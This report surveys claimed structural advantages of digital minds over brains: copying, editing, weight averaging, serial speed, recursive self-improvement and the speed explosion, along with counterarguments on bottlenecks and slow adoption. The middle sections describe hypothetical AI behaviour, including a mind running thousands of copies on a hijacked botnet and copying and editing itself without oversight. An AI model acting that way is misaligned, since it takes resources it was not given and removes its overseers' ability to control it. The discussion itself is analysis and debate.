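# Structural advantages of digital minds over human brains: copying, editing, communication and serial computation

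## What a digital mind is, and how it differs physically from a brain

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The term covers both AI systems that engineers design or train and uploads, also called whole brain emulations, which are programs that would reproduce a particular human brain. Nobody has made an upload of a human. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, used the term in this broad sense and asked what such minds might do that humans cannot. Some writers, such as aviparrack in *Digital Minds*, use it more narrowly for artificial systems that could matter morally because they might have experiences. The debate about capabilities leaves open whether digital minds have experiences, since a program may plan or calculate well whether or not it feels anything.

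Designers of an AI system can use any algorithm that works, even one that works very differently from a brain. Makers of an upload have to reproduce what the brain does, in whatever detail turns out to matter, which could take far more computing power. Sotala cites estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations per second for running an upload at the speed of a living person. Estimates from the 1990s for a human-level AI that isn't an upload range from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. The width of both ranges reflects how uncertain the estimates were.

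A program can talk like a person without being an upload of that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on a diary. The model may pick up the writer's style and opinions, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory trace itself or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

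### Neurons and their wiring

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Inputs from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, and the effect of each input soon fades. If enough inputs that raise the voltage arrive close together, it crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse of about the same size every time. The spike travels down the axon, a long thin fibre, to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical, which pushes the next neuron towards or away from its own threshold. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains this cycle and how programmers imitate it.

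Spikes look much alike, so a neuron conveys information largely through when and how often it fires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the peak firing rate at about 200 spikes per second, in a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI Impacts reproduces as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

A brain stores what it learns mostly by changing its synapses: some grow stronger, some weaken, new ones form and old ones disappear. Making an upload would therefore require reading what a person has learned from the physical structure of their brain. To map a brain's wiring today, Zanichelli and colleagues write, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each section with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every fibre from slice to slice while people correct the errors. This destroys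 the brain and yields only a wiring diagram, called a connectome. As Mineault points out, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, and the electrical properties of the cells.

Complete maps exist only for small animals, such as the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons. The 2024 map of an adult female fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male's whole central nervous system (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, 2026). It has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, according to Leong (*Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, 2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli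 and colleagues count only 104 neurons in it that people have fully checked.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed its head and turned towards a smell. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука discussed the claim in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) (roughly, "Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"). The article explained how a map becomes a working model, using a 2024 simulation of the fly brain from Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley. The simulation used measured wiring and numbers of contacts. A separate program predicted from images which chemical each synapse uses, and every neuron got the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure those cell by cell. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity still spread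 through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions and contradicted others.

In later demonstrations, hobbyists connected the male fly's map to video games, but Mineault writes of these that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades" away.

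### Artificial neural networks

The digital minds that people actually argue about today are mostly large language models, which are artificial neural networks. Their parts borrow names from biology and resemble neurons loosely. A unit in such a network receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

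If a unit receives inputs of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is −2. Under a common rule that turns negative values into zero, the unit passes on zero. If the second weight were 1, it would pass on 4. Training adjusts the weights, many billions of them in a large model, to reduce the network's errors on examples. The weights store what the network has learned, much as synapses store a brain's knowledge.

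Designers arrange the units in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, the layers transform those numbers, and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after discarding the very unlikely ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this for the company's model Claude, where the remaining candidates typically account for 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

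The weights stay fixed throughout this process. A brain does not separate learning from use in this way, because its synapses change while it works. Most language models can keep what they work out during a conversation only as text or as stored intermediate results associated with that text. Developers use this by having the model write out its intermediate reasoning before its answer. This chain of thought lets the model record partial results and use extra forward passes to build on them.

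### Why software can leave its machine

A trained network is a file of numbers together with a program that computes with them. Neither depends on a particular chip, so if a machine breaks, its owner can load the file onto another. Large models do not fit on one chip. Anthropic spreads each copy of Claude over tens of chips or more. It runs the model on hardware from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and aims for answers of the same quality from all three.

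In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that digital computers are expensive to run and need precise manufacture, but in return exactly the same model can run on physically different machines, which makes it "immortal". A brain computes with the quirks of its own cells, which differ from those of any other brain, so a list of one person's synaptic strengths would be useless to anyone else, even if someone could obtain it. When a brain dies, its knowledge is lost except for what the person has managed to teach, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

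He adds that engineers could build computers that work more like the brain. Such a machine would use very low-power analog circuits, which compute with continuous voltages instead of exact digits, and would learn to exploit the quirks of its own components. It would use much less energy than a digital computer, but it would be mortal, meaning that what it had learned would be lost when its hardware failed. The separation of software from hardware is therefore a feature of digital machines in particular, and it requires more electricity.

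It has a limit in practice too, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add rounded numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues, traces differences in language models' output to this effect. Different chips split up the additions differently, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model writes. The rest of the output may then diverge. Across twelve hardware and software set-ups, the same weights produced scores on a mathematics test that differed by up to 9%,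 even though the model always took the most probable token, with no added randomness.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, addressed the problem by fixing the order of addition in advance for the network's linear layers, the multiplications by weights that make up most of the computation. Three generations of NVIDIA chips then produced results identical to the last bit in all seven test cases. Under an earlier method that let the order vary by chip, the results from all three had not fully matched in any case. Ordinary bugs can also change a model's output. Anthropic found that on Google's chips, parts of its program ran at different levels of precision and identified different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from consideration altogether. So the same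 weights behave the same on any suitable chip only up to rounding error, and only with careful engineering. Brains have nothing comparable, since no one can load the contents of one into another.

### Steps, delays and channels

Much of the argument about digital minds depends on the difference between parallel and serial computation. A household with five loads of laundry, five washing machines and five dryers can do all the loads at the same time, which is like parallel computation. But each load has to be washed before it can be dried and dried before it can be folded. These steps are serial, and extra machines can't shorten the sequence. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The laundry has a serial depth of three, regardless of the number of loads.

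Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, put the limit into a formula in 1967. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If nine tenths of a program's work can run in parallel, ten processors speed it up by a factor of about 5.3, and no number of processors can speed it up by more than a factor of 10. Sotala also cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that mostly the parallel part of the work grows. Extra hardware may therefore give a more thorough answer in the same time, even when it can't give a faster one.

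Brains compute in parallel, with billions of neurons active at once. An artificial neural network combines parallel and serial computation. All the units in a layer can be computed at the same time, but the layers have to be computed one after another, as do the tokens of a reply.

Latency and bandwidth also affect how well the parts of a system can work together. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part to another, and bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries per second. A van that moves a library across a country has high bandwidth but also high latency, since nobody at the other end can read a word until the next day. A telephone call delivers each word almost at once but carries only a few words per second. Axons, speech and the cables between chips all have a latency and a bandwidth.

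### The four proposed advantages

A structural advantage is an advantage a mind would have because it is software on digital hardware. The literature contains long lists of these advantages, with Bostrom's and Sotala's among the best known, but four claims matter most.

- **Copying:** whoever holds the stored state of a digital mind can start as many running copies as the hardware allows, each with everything the original had learned.
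- **Editing:** a programmer, or the mind itself, can read and overwrite any number in that stored state, and can undo the change if it goes badly.
- **Communication:** digital minds, and the parts of a single one, can exchange information over channels with much higher bandwidth and lower latency than speech or axons provide.
- **Serial depth:** a digital mind can get through a much longer chain of dependent steps in a given time than a brain can.

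Computers can also be larger than brains. A skull and a body's energy supply limit the number of neurons, whereas the owner of a data centre can add another building. The usual argument that more hardware would make a better mind relies on an analogy with brains. Bostrom starts by observing that humans achieve far more than other apes despite fairly small differences in brain volume and wiring. Sotala cites studies in which bigger brains go with higher intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and infers that more parallel power could make a mind more intelligent in general. This inference holds only if those correlations are real and result from the amount of hardware rather than something else that varies with it.

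A structural advantage is one that a mind on a computer would have over a mind in a brain even if both had the same algorithm and the same experience. This definition excludes the benefits of better algorithms and better training, which are easy to confuse with structural advantages. A better algorithm doesn't count because a person can often adopt it too, for example by learning a quicker way to do long division. Better algorithms can still matter more than better hardware. Sotala reports that computers became about 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from better hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms.

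The effects of training are harder to separate from those of structure. A language model that knows more law than any lawyer may do so because it has read more, which looks like an advantage of data. But Hinton gives a structural explanation for how it could read so much. Thousands of identical copies can each study different material and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains from what all of them have read.

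## The case that the advantages are large

Before large language models existed, Sotala and Bostrom each listed things a digital mind could do that a human could not. Both lists had many items, including the ability of copies to pool what they learn. People who think the advantages are large argue partly from these lists and partly from how the items combine.

### The advantages one by one

Sotala judges each advantage by how much it adds to a mind's optimization power, its general ability to achieve its goals. Optimization power is broader than intelligence because it includes resources and allies, so a thousand ordinary minds that work well together could have more of it than one brilliant mind. He groups the advantages under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human minds.

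His baseline is a computer just large enough to give a digital mind about the processing power and memory of a brain, and he counts anything beyond that as a hardware advantage. Small differences in speed add up, so a mind that runs 10% faster than a person gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Extra parallel power might let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

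Self-improvement covers everything a mind could gain by changing its own program. In the simplest case, it could read a paper describing a faster version of an algorithm it uses and switch to that version. More ambitiously, it could design new mental modules, which are parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information. Sotala borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who imagined a "codic cortex" for computer code. It would recognise two programs as the same procedure even if one used a loop and the other repeatedly called itself, just as human vision recognises an object as blue under both yellow and red light.

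Some of the co-operative advantages come from copying. A person needs two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware it runs on. Copies might also work together better than people do. In a large human group, members benefit from a shared good whether or not they contribute, so selfish members hold back. Designers could build a mind with no self-interest, whose copies would have no reason to hold back. Copies would also misunderstand each other less, since they would associate the same concept with each word.

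The fourth category covers flaws in human reasoning. When people estimate how much a company will grow in five years, they often answer an easier question, such as how fast it has grown so far. A digital mind could edit out a habit like this, or never have it. Most of this category falls outside the definition of a structural advantage, because a mind without the bias has a better algorithm, and only the ability to edit the bias out comes from being software.

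The ten advantages Bostrom lists in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces overlap heavily with Sotala's. Bostrom compares humans with other apes and infers that the far greater changes open to machines will probably have even more profound consequences. The first five rows of the table are his hardware advantages and the last five are his software advantages. The right-hand column gives this report's judgement, not Bostrom's, on whether anyone would have to understand how the mind works to get the benefit.

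| Advantage | Bostrom's reason | Does someone have to understand the mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | A processor at 2 GHz runs ten million times faster than a neuron's peak firing rate | No, if the program can use the speed |
| Internal communication | Light travels far faster than signals in axons, so a machine can be much bigger than a brain and still act as one unit | Yes, to design a mind that uses the extra size |
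| Number of elements | Skulls and metabolism limit brains, while a computer can fill a warehouse | Yes, for the same reason |
| Storage | Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information | Yes for working memory, no for stored files |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Transistors are more reliable than neurons, and processors do not tire after a few hours | Mostly no |
| Editing | Experimenters could add neurons to one area of an upload and watch the effect | No for trial and error, yes for planned changes |
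| Copying | Copies can quickly fill the available hardware, and each starts with the original's knowledge | No |
| Shared goals | A "copy clan" of near-identical programs avoids the conflicts of human groups | Partly, since each copy might still put itself first |
| Memory sharing | A billion copies could synchronise so that each knows what any of them learned in the past hour | No for identical networks, yes for minds built differently |
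| New modules | People have dedicated machinery for sight, and a machine could have it for engineering or business strategy | Yes |

Bostrom acknowledges that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a common format, and he says the first uploads would not be able to swap memories this way. He also wrote in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers. His case for a digital advantage rested on how fast computers were improving and on physical limits far above anything biology can reach.

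Sotala's case likewise depends on two conditions, one of which is how fast hardware grows. If engineers learn to write the software for a digital mind only after powerful computers have become common, there will be far more hardware available than the first such mind needs, a situation called a hardware overhang. Sotala gives the example of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He takes the largest estimate he found, 350,000 machines, and assumes computers a hundred times faster than those of 2012 and a mind that needs 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. The botnet could then run about 12,000 copies of the mind. This result depends almost entirely on the last assumption. If the mind needed 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the bottom of the range he cites for uploads, the same botnet could not run one copy.

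His other condition is how easily anyone can modify a mind. The core of general intelligence might fit into a compact theory, as gravity does in general relativity. Or it might be a collection of separate tools and special tricks, in which case improving it could be slow and difficult. Sotala says that six advantages depend to some degree on minds being easy to understand and modify: parallel power, overcoming biases, new modules, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Parallel power is included because a program can't use idle processors to think more broadly until someone redesigns it to do so. Serial speed and copying are not among the six, so even a badly understood mind would have them.

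### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton's argument concerns a kind of sharing that engineers already use to train neural networks. He starts by comparing mortal hardware, whose knowledge is lost when it fails, with digital hardware, which can run the same model anywhere. Mortal hardware, such as a brain, uses less energy. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises talks, Hinton said in a lecture that brains also grow cheaply, without precise factories.

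Hinton thinks that, despite these savings, mortal hardware is at a disadvantage when it has to learn. Digital networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The calculation requires a good model of what every unit does to its inputs, which a digital machine has because its units all follow the same known rule. An analog machine that exploits the quirks of its own parts lacks such a model, so it needs another way to learn. Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any method anyone has found for analog hardware.

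The other disadvantage of a mortal machine is that it can pass on knowledge only by teaching, while identical digital copies can average their weight changes. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training on chemistry would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on law would lower it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. They average the changes to every other weight in the network in the same way.

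It may seem odd that averaging preserves what each copy learned, since it could just as well blur everything together. The reason it works is a simple fact of calculus. Let *L<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) be the error that a network with weights *w* makes on the material of copy *i*, and let ∇*L<sub>i</sub>*(*w*) be the list of slopes that shows how that error responds to a small change in each weight. For *n* copies,

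$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L_i(w)=\nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(w)\right)$$

The left side is the average of the slopes that the copies calculate separately, and the right side is the slope that a single network would calculate from all of the material. So when the copies start from the same weights and average after each small step, they learn as one network would from everything they were trained on, in a fraction of the time. Averaging is one of the few forms of skill transfer that work without anyone knowing what the weights mean. The copies must be identical, and in training rather than in ordinary use.

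Hinton said on a 2026 podcast that he had "always believed" that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). Then he realised that digital systems could share knowledge in a way brains can't. In Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize in Physics in December 2024, he said that their skill at sharing probably means "digital intelligence is just a better form of intelligence than us", and that this was what had worried him (University of Toronto, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, 2024). In an interview that week, he said he had always thought superintelligence was a long way off (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). By then he guessed there was a 50% chance of AI smarter than people within four to 19 years.

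Pooled learning can give a digital system far more knowledge than a person can acquire in a lifetime. The argument gives weaker support to the separate claim that such a system can also reason better. Hinton calls large-scale digital computation "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology, but says only that it "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

He has repeated the argument since. In June 2025 he told an audience in Bristol that digital minds have two huge advantages, immortality and the sharing of weights, and that the second makes them millions of times more efficient than people at exchanging information, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. In a Toronto talk that year, he concluded that digital computation is preferable if enough energy is available, according to notes by justunsix in *Frontiers of AI*. His 2026 lectures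 have been more about how to respond to AI. In January he spoke at Queen's University on living with superintelligent AI, and in May he spoke at MIT about how people might coexist with it, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* describes his proposal to train AI to have something like maternal instincts towards humans. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators and joined the call to slow AI development, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026).

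### How the advantages could multiply

An advantage that looks modest alone may matter much more if it strengthens another. Sotala describes how copying could help with editing. A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification. It would test the copies over a long period, delete those whose changes did harm or made no difference, and keep the best. The improved version could then replace the old one on every machine. If the change made the mind better at finding improvements, the next round would go better too. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement. In Sotala's example, a mind improves its pattern recognition and so notices inefficiencies in its own program. It fixes them and uses the freed processing time to look for more.

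Large numbers of copies can make up for a lack of understanding. Suppose that one random modification in 10,000 helps, and nobody can tell in advance which. An experimenter with a single subject would need about 10,000 attempts on average. With 10,000 copies, each with its own random modification, one round of testing has a 63% chance of including at least one helpful modification, and with 50,000 copies the chance is above 99%. If a flaw takes a year to show, the test might still take a year, however many copies there are. Running the copies at a higher serial speed would shorten it.

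Nearly every step in this loop is possible with any software. People already copy programs, restore old versions and send out updates. Making a random change requires only the ability to write to the file. But the loop also needs a test that can tell a real improvement from a change that only looks like one, and that test could be hard to design for a mind. Understanding how the mind works would greatly speed up the search, because an engineer who knows what a part does can skip most changes that would break it.

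People improve themselves through tools, schools and institutions, but the core of the human brain has stayed the same. An organisation can hire more staff much as a digital mind can start more copies, but Sotala argues that this adds parallel power without adding serial speed, that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that they cannot give their members new mental modules.

Economists have a way to ask whether such a loop would speed up or run out of steam. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a version in which AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI's software and *C* the amount of computing power it can use. The amount of research labour is then *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many digital researchers. The rate at which efficiency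 improves, written *Ȧ*, is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for the fact that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their useful work, because they duplicate each other's efforts and get in each other's way. The exponent *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed amount of computing power, growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 2.3 times as fast. If *β* is 0.9 instead, each doubling makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, and growth is slower than exponential.

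So whether copying and editing reinforce each other depends on whether extra researchers speed up progress more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it. The copies in this model get cheaper but not smarter, and Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound because digital researchers could also work on their own intelligence. Money might add another feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy in which automated research raises output, and the higher output pays for more research.

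Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*). Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the researcher Lilian Weng left a company she had co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI might be able to design its successor mainly because its training had made it a good researcher. Its structural advantages, in how many copies could do the same work and how fast they ran, would then determine how much further the process went.

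### The speed explosion

The purest example of an advantage that feeds on itself involves no editing at all. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because human engineers keep designing better ones. Now let digital minds do the designing, on the computers they design. After two years their computers are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the following two years' worth in six months, and so on. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes this argument from Yudkowsky, who made it in 1996, and traces the underlying idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The total time is

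$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so computing speed would become infinite. Hutter does not expect this to happen literally, since the laws of physics probably rule it out. But he notes that computers are so far from their physical limits that the process could transform the world long before reaching them. Sotala cites an estimate of 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second for a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter, while the highest figure he gives for running an upload is 10<sup>25</sup>.

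The calculation's weak point is that it assumes every part of the work speeds up. Digital researchers can think faster on faster computers, but factories still have to make the chips, which Sotala names as a possible bottleneck. A delay there would matter, because Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero.

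A bottleneck can keep the speed of digital minds from becoming infinite and still leave an extraordinary increase. Suppose that each new generation of computers takes 21 months to design at human speed and three months to manufacture, and that manufacturing never gets faster. The first doubling of speed still takes two years, the second takes 13.5 months and the third just over eight, but no doubling can take less than three months. Ten doublings, which make the minds about a thousand times faster, take six years, compared with four if manufacturing had sped up as well. After that, speed rises about sixteenfold a year until something else limits it.

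Much larger bottlenecks are possible. If manufacturing took 18 months of the original two years, ten doublings would take about 16 years. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking, and anyone who expects a speed explosion must assume that most of it is.

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion because faster minds are not necessarily smarter. If a whole society of uploads and its surroundings sped up together, its members might notice no difference. People outside would see centuries of science and politics pass in a few years, even though no individual upload had become more intelligent. That speed alone may give the society a sufficient advantage over outside competitors.

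The speed explosion requires only that digital minds can do the research and that their programs run faster on the new machines. Nobody has to understand how the minds work. Sotala already saw a problem with the second requirement in 2012, because computers were gaining power mostly by doing more work in parallel. A future machine might therefore have much more power than a brain but run a digital mind only modestly faster. He also thought that sudden takeoffs had perhaps received too much attention. Digital minds could stay fairly weak for years or decades, he wrote, and become much more powerful only when a breakthrough in hardware or software let them use advantages they already had.

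## The case that the advantages are smaller, or that only some are real

Sotala also reports an objection that would apply however fast computers became. In 2010 James Bach argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents, more powerful than any one person. He thought human-level AI would make such organisations stronger but not different in kind. For example, a law firm with 500 lawyers can already work on 500 cases at once. Its files outlast the people who wrote them, and a recruit can read in a week what a predecessor took a year to find out. If Bach is right, organisations already have the advantages of copying, shared memory and parallel work, and software would only increase them.

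### What organisations and culture already supply

According to Meyer in *The Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas see a similar pattern in history, in which every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved knowledge from people's heads into institutions.

Sotala's point that extra staff add parallel power but no serial speed counts against this view. A thousand more lawyers can't speed up an argument that one person has to follow from start to finish. Groups are also prone to groupthink, and a small faction can redirect an organisation to its own ends. Copies with the same goals would have less reason to form factions, but they might be more prone to groupthink because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

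Organisations are also bad at copying what they know. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, can write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks and each employee knows different ones. A rival can't simply copy that workforce, but anyone who held the files of a digital workforce with the same skills could copy it. So organisations provide parallel work and shared records, but they copy what they know only slowly and partially.

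François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, took the objection further in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools, mathematics and other people. Children who grow up without human company never learn to speak, and he inferred that a superior brain would achieve little without the right surroundings. He also argued that building a human-level AI takes a whole civilisation, not one person, and concluded that no single AI could build a better one alone either.

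Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He agreed that a mind needs experience of the world, but saw no reason to think it needs decades' worth. Chollet had also observed that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional control over their circumstances. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have about the same size, speed and design, so differences between people are weak evidence about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Someone who had met only chimpanzees could use Chollet's reasoning to conclude that no primate would ever reach the Moon.

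Yudkowsky's best evidence about groups is a chess game. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed the result partly to how little information people can exchange by speech, which would suggest that brains with better connections could combine more effectively. One game can't establish that. The crowd may have lost because the work of finding a good chess move is hard to divide, in which case faster communication would have helped very little.

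Part of Chollet's essay depends on a theorem. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and Chollet inferred that general intelligence doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and a poor guide to the limits of AI. Yudkowsky explained the trouble with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

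$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

A rule that estimates a coin's bias from its past flips gives heads a chance of about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn any bias a coin might have, though it can't beat guessing on a fair coin. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible sequence of flips, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn. The real world is full of patterns, so one mind can be better than another at a very wide range of real problems.

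In posts from March 2026 that Smith quotes, Chollet wrote that intelligence is a ratio with an upper limit, and that raising it is like "making the ball rounder" because improvements hardly matter past a certain point. He granted that machines will have greater speed and unlimited memory, but said that people can get most of these benefits from external tools. This is plainly true of storage, but a notebook or database doesn't enlarge working memory, so a person who owns a million pages can still compare only a few ideas at a time. Smith adds that people have to simplify what they notice before they can explain it to each other. Some regularities may be too complex to simplify this way, in which case no group of people could use them, however large.

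Yudkowsky cites the program AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to the claim that a mind has to rely on accumulated culture. Human players had built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a program can play out a game in moments, so AlphaGo Zero got its results almost immediately, whereas finding out whether a drug is safe may take years.

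### When the world sets the pace

In the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, Chollet said that self-improvement does not end in an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, they would get that 50-fold speedup only if thinking took up about 98% of the work. If it took up half, even infinitely fast thought would only double the pace.

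In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the bottleneck outside AI research. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from innovation, which means turning the method into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and their use has to spread through society, which may require new laws and differently organised firms. This spread is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous. Suppose a model can read medical scans better than a doctor. Someone still has to build a product around it, a regulator has to approve the product, and hospitals have to buy it and change how they work. Running a thousand more copies of the model would speed up very little of this process.

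In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that there is a big gap between models and products, and that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six claims from the essay that shares the slides' title, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Both sides could be partly right. AI companies can use their own systems without waiting for hospitals to adopt them, so AI research could speed up a great deal inside data centres while most of the economy changes slowly.

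Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and GitHub, the website where many of them store their work, has a record of each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing them with non-users in the same year would have been less reliable, because some apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

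The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, the first agents write and edit code alongside the person, and later agents can finish a task alone. Developers save related changes together as a commit. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a request for colleagues to check it and merge it into the project. A release is a finished version for users. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

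| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines what the AI produces, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that neither input is much use in place of the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, a choice made here only to keep the arithmetic simple, the output *Y* of one stage is

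$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When *X* and human effort *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. If *H* stays at 1, doubling *X* raises *Y* to 1.21, and no increase in *X* can raise *Y* above 1.26. The gain shrinks again at the next stage, where someone has to review the previous stage's output.

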